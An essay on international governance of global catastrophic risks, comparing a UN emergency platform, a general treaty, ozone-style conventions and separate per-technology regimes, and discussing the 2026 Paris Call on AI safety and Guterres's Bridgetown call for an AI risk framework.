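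The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an emergency platform in 2021 and gave details in 2023. It would be a set of agreed procedures for bringing governments, UN agencies, companies and others together in a crisis, not a permanent institution. The proposal covered several kinds of global shock, including pandemics, releases of biological agents, cyberattacks and unforeseen events. This is the closest the UN has come to an all-hazards approach to global catastrophes, but the platform would start only after a crisis began, so it would not help prevent one.

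A general treaty could cover prevention. In a 2013 article, the lawyer Grant Wilson proposed one for catastrophic risks from emerging technologies, which would include an expert body, laboratory safeguards and oversight of scientific publications. Negotiators would first have to agree on which risks counted. *A safe governance space for humanity* (Fisher and Sandberg, 2022) includes risks likely to harm tens of millions of people or cost trillions of dollars, which would cover another Covid-19. Stauffer and colleagues set the threshold at a tenth of humanity, at least 40 times Covid's estimated death toll. A government worried about inspections would have good reason to insist on the higher threshold, because the treaty would then cover fewer risks.

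The ozone treaties suggest a way round this. Governments signed a general convention in 1985 and added binding limits two years later. A convention on existential risk could start with duties to assess risks and warn other countries, leaving stricter rules on AI or biology to later agreements that each country could join separately.

The last option is to keep a separate regime for each technology. Governments banned the use of chemical and biological weapons together in 1925, but later split the subjects because a full ban on biological weapons was easier to negotiate. This let them agree on the biological ban in 1972, about twenty years before the chemical one, but only the chemical ban provided for inspectors.

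Separate regimes look better for detailed rules, since inspecting a data centre has little in common with inspecting a laboratory. Like separate national agencies, they are worse at handling overlaps such as AI-assisted work on pathogens. An emergency platform could connect an AI regime and a health regime after an attack, but connecting them beforehand would require a standing duty to share warnings.

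### Paris and Bridgetown

The most recent international steps concern AI alone. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a Turkish news report by Anadolu Ajansı, also lists four non-profit signatories and reports that others can still join. The United States, China, Britain, Google and Meta are not on its list.

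The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a signatory could do very little and still not clearly break it.

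A country can decline to sign the declaration and still support international rules. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The American government has so far preferred to deal with companies directly. In September Trump gathered executives to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). China didn't sign the declaration either, though its own security commission covers both AI and biosecurity. Without the two countries that lead in AI, a declaration can shape expectations but can't do much about the race between them.

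Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres went further at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, calling on UN members to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

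Many governments at the summit cared at least as much about access to AI as about its risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of computing power and that the final statement urged more investment in AI in poorer countries. These demands may make an agreement more likely, because richer countries can offer to meet them in return for safety rules.

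A year is very little time to work on the AI framework. In 2023 Guterres called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and in Bridgetown he was still calling for action against these weapons. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all the work on the framework.

The Paris and Bridgetown meetings were about AI, so they are weak evidence that governments don't want a joint remit. Responses to broader proposals are better evidence. In 2012 governments declined to create a UN ombudsman for future generations. In 2024 they asked the Secretary-General only to draw up procedures for emergency platforms, which they would then consider. They seem willing to discuss shared responses to a crisis, but much less willing to create a permanent office that might criticise them beforehand.

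The interest in AI could still help with the most important overlap, between AI and biology. If governments agree to report AI incidents and near misses to one another, they could also require that any report about dangerous biology go to health authorities. They could do this by adding a clause to the framework, without creating a new organisation. The clause would have to name national agencies as well as the WHO, because the United States is no longer a WHO member.
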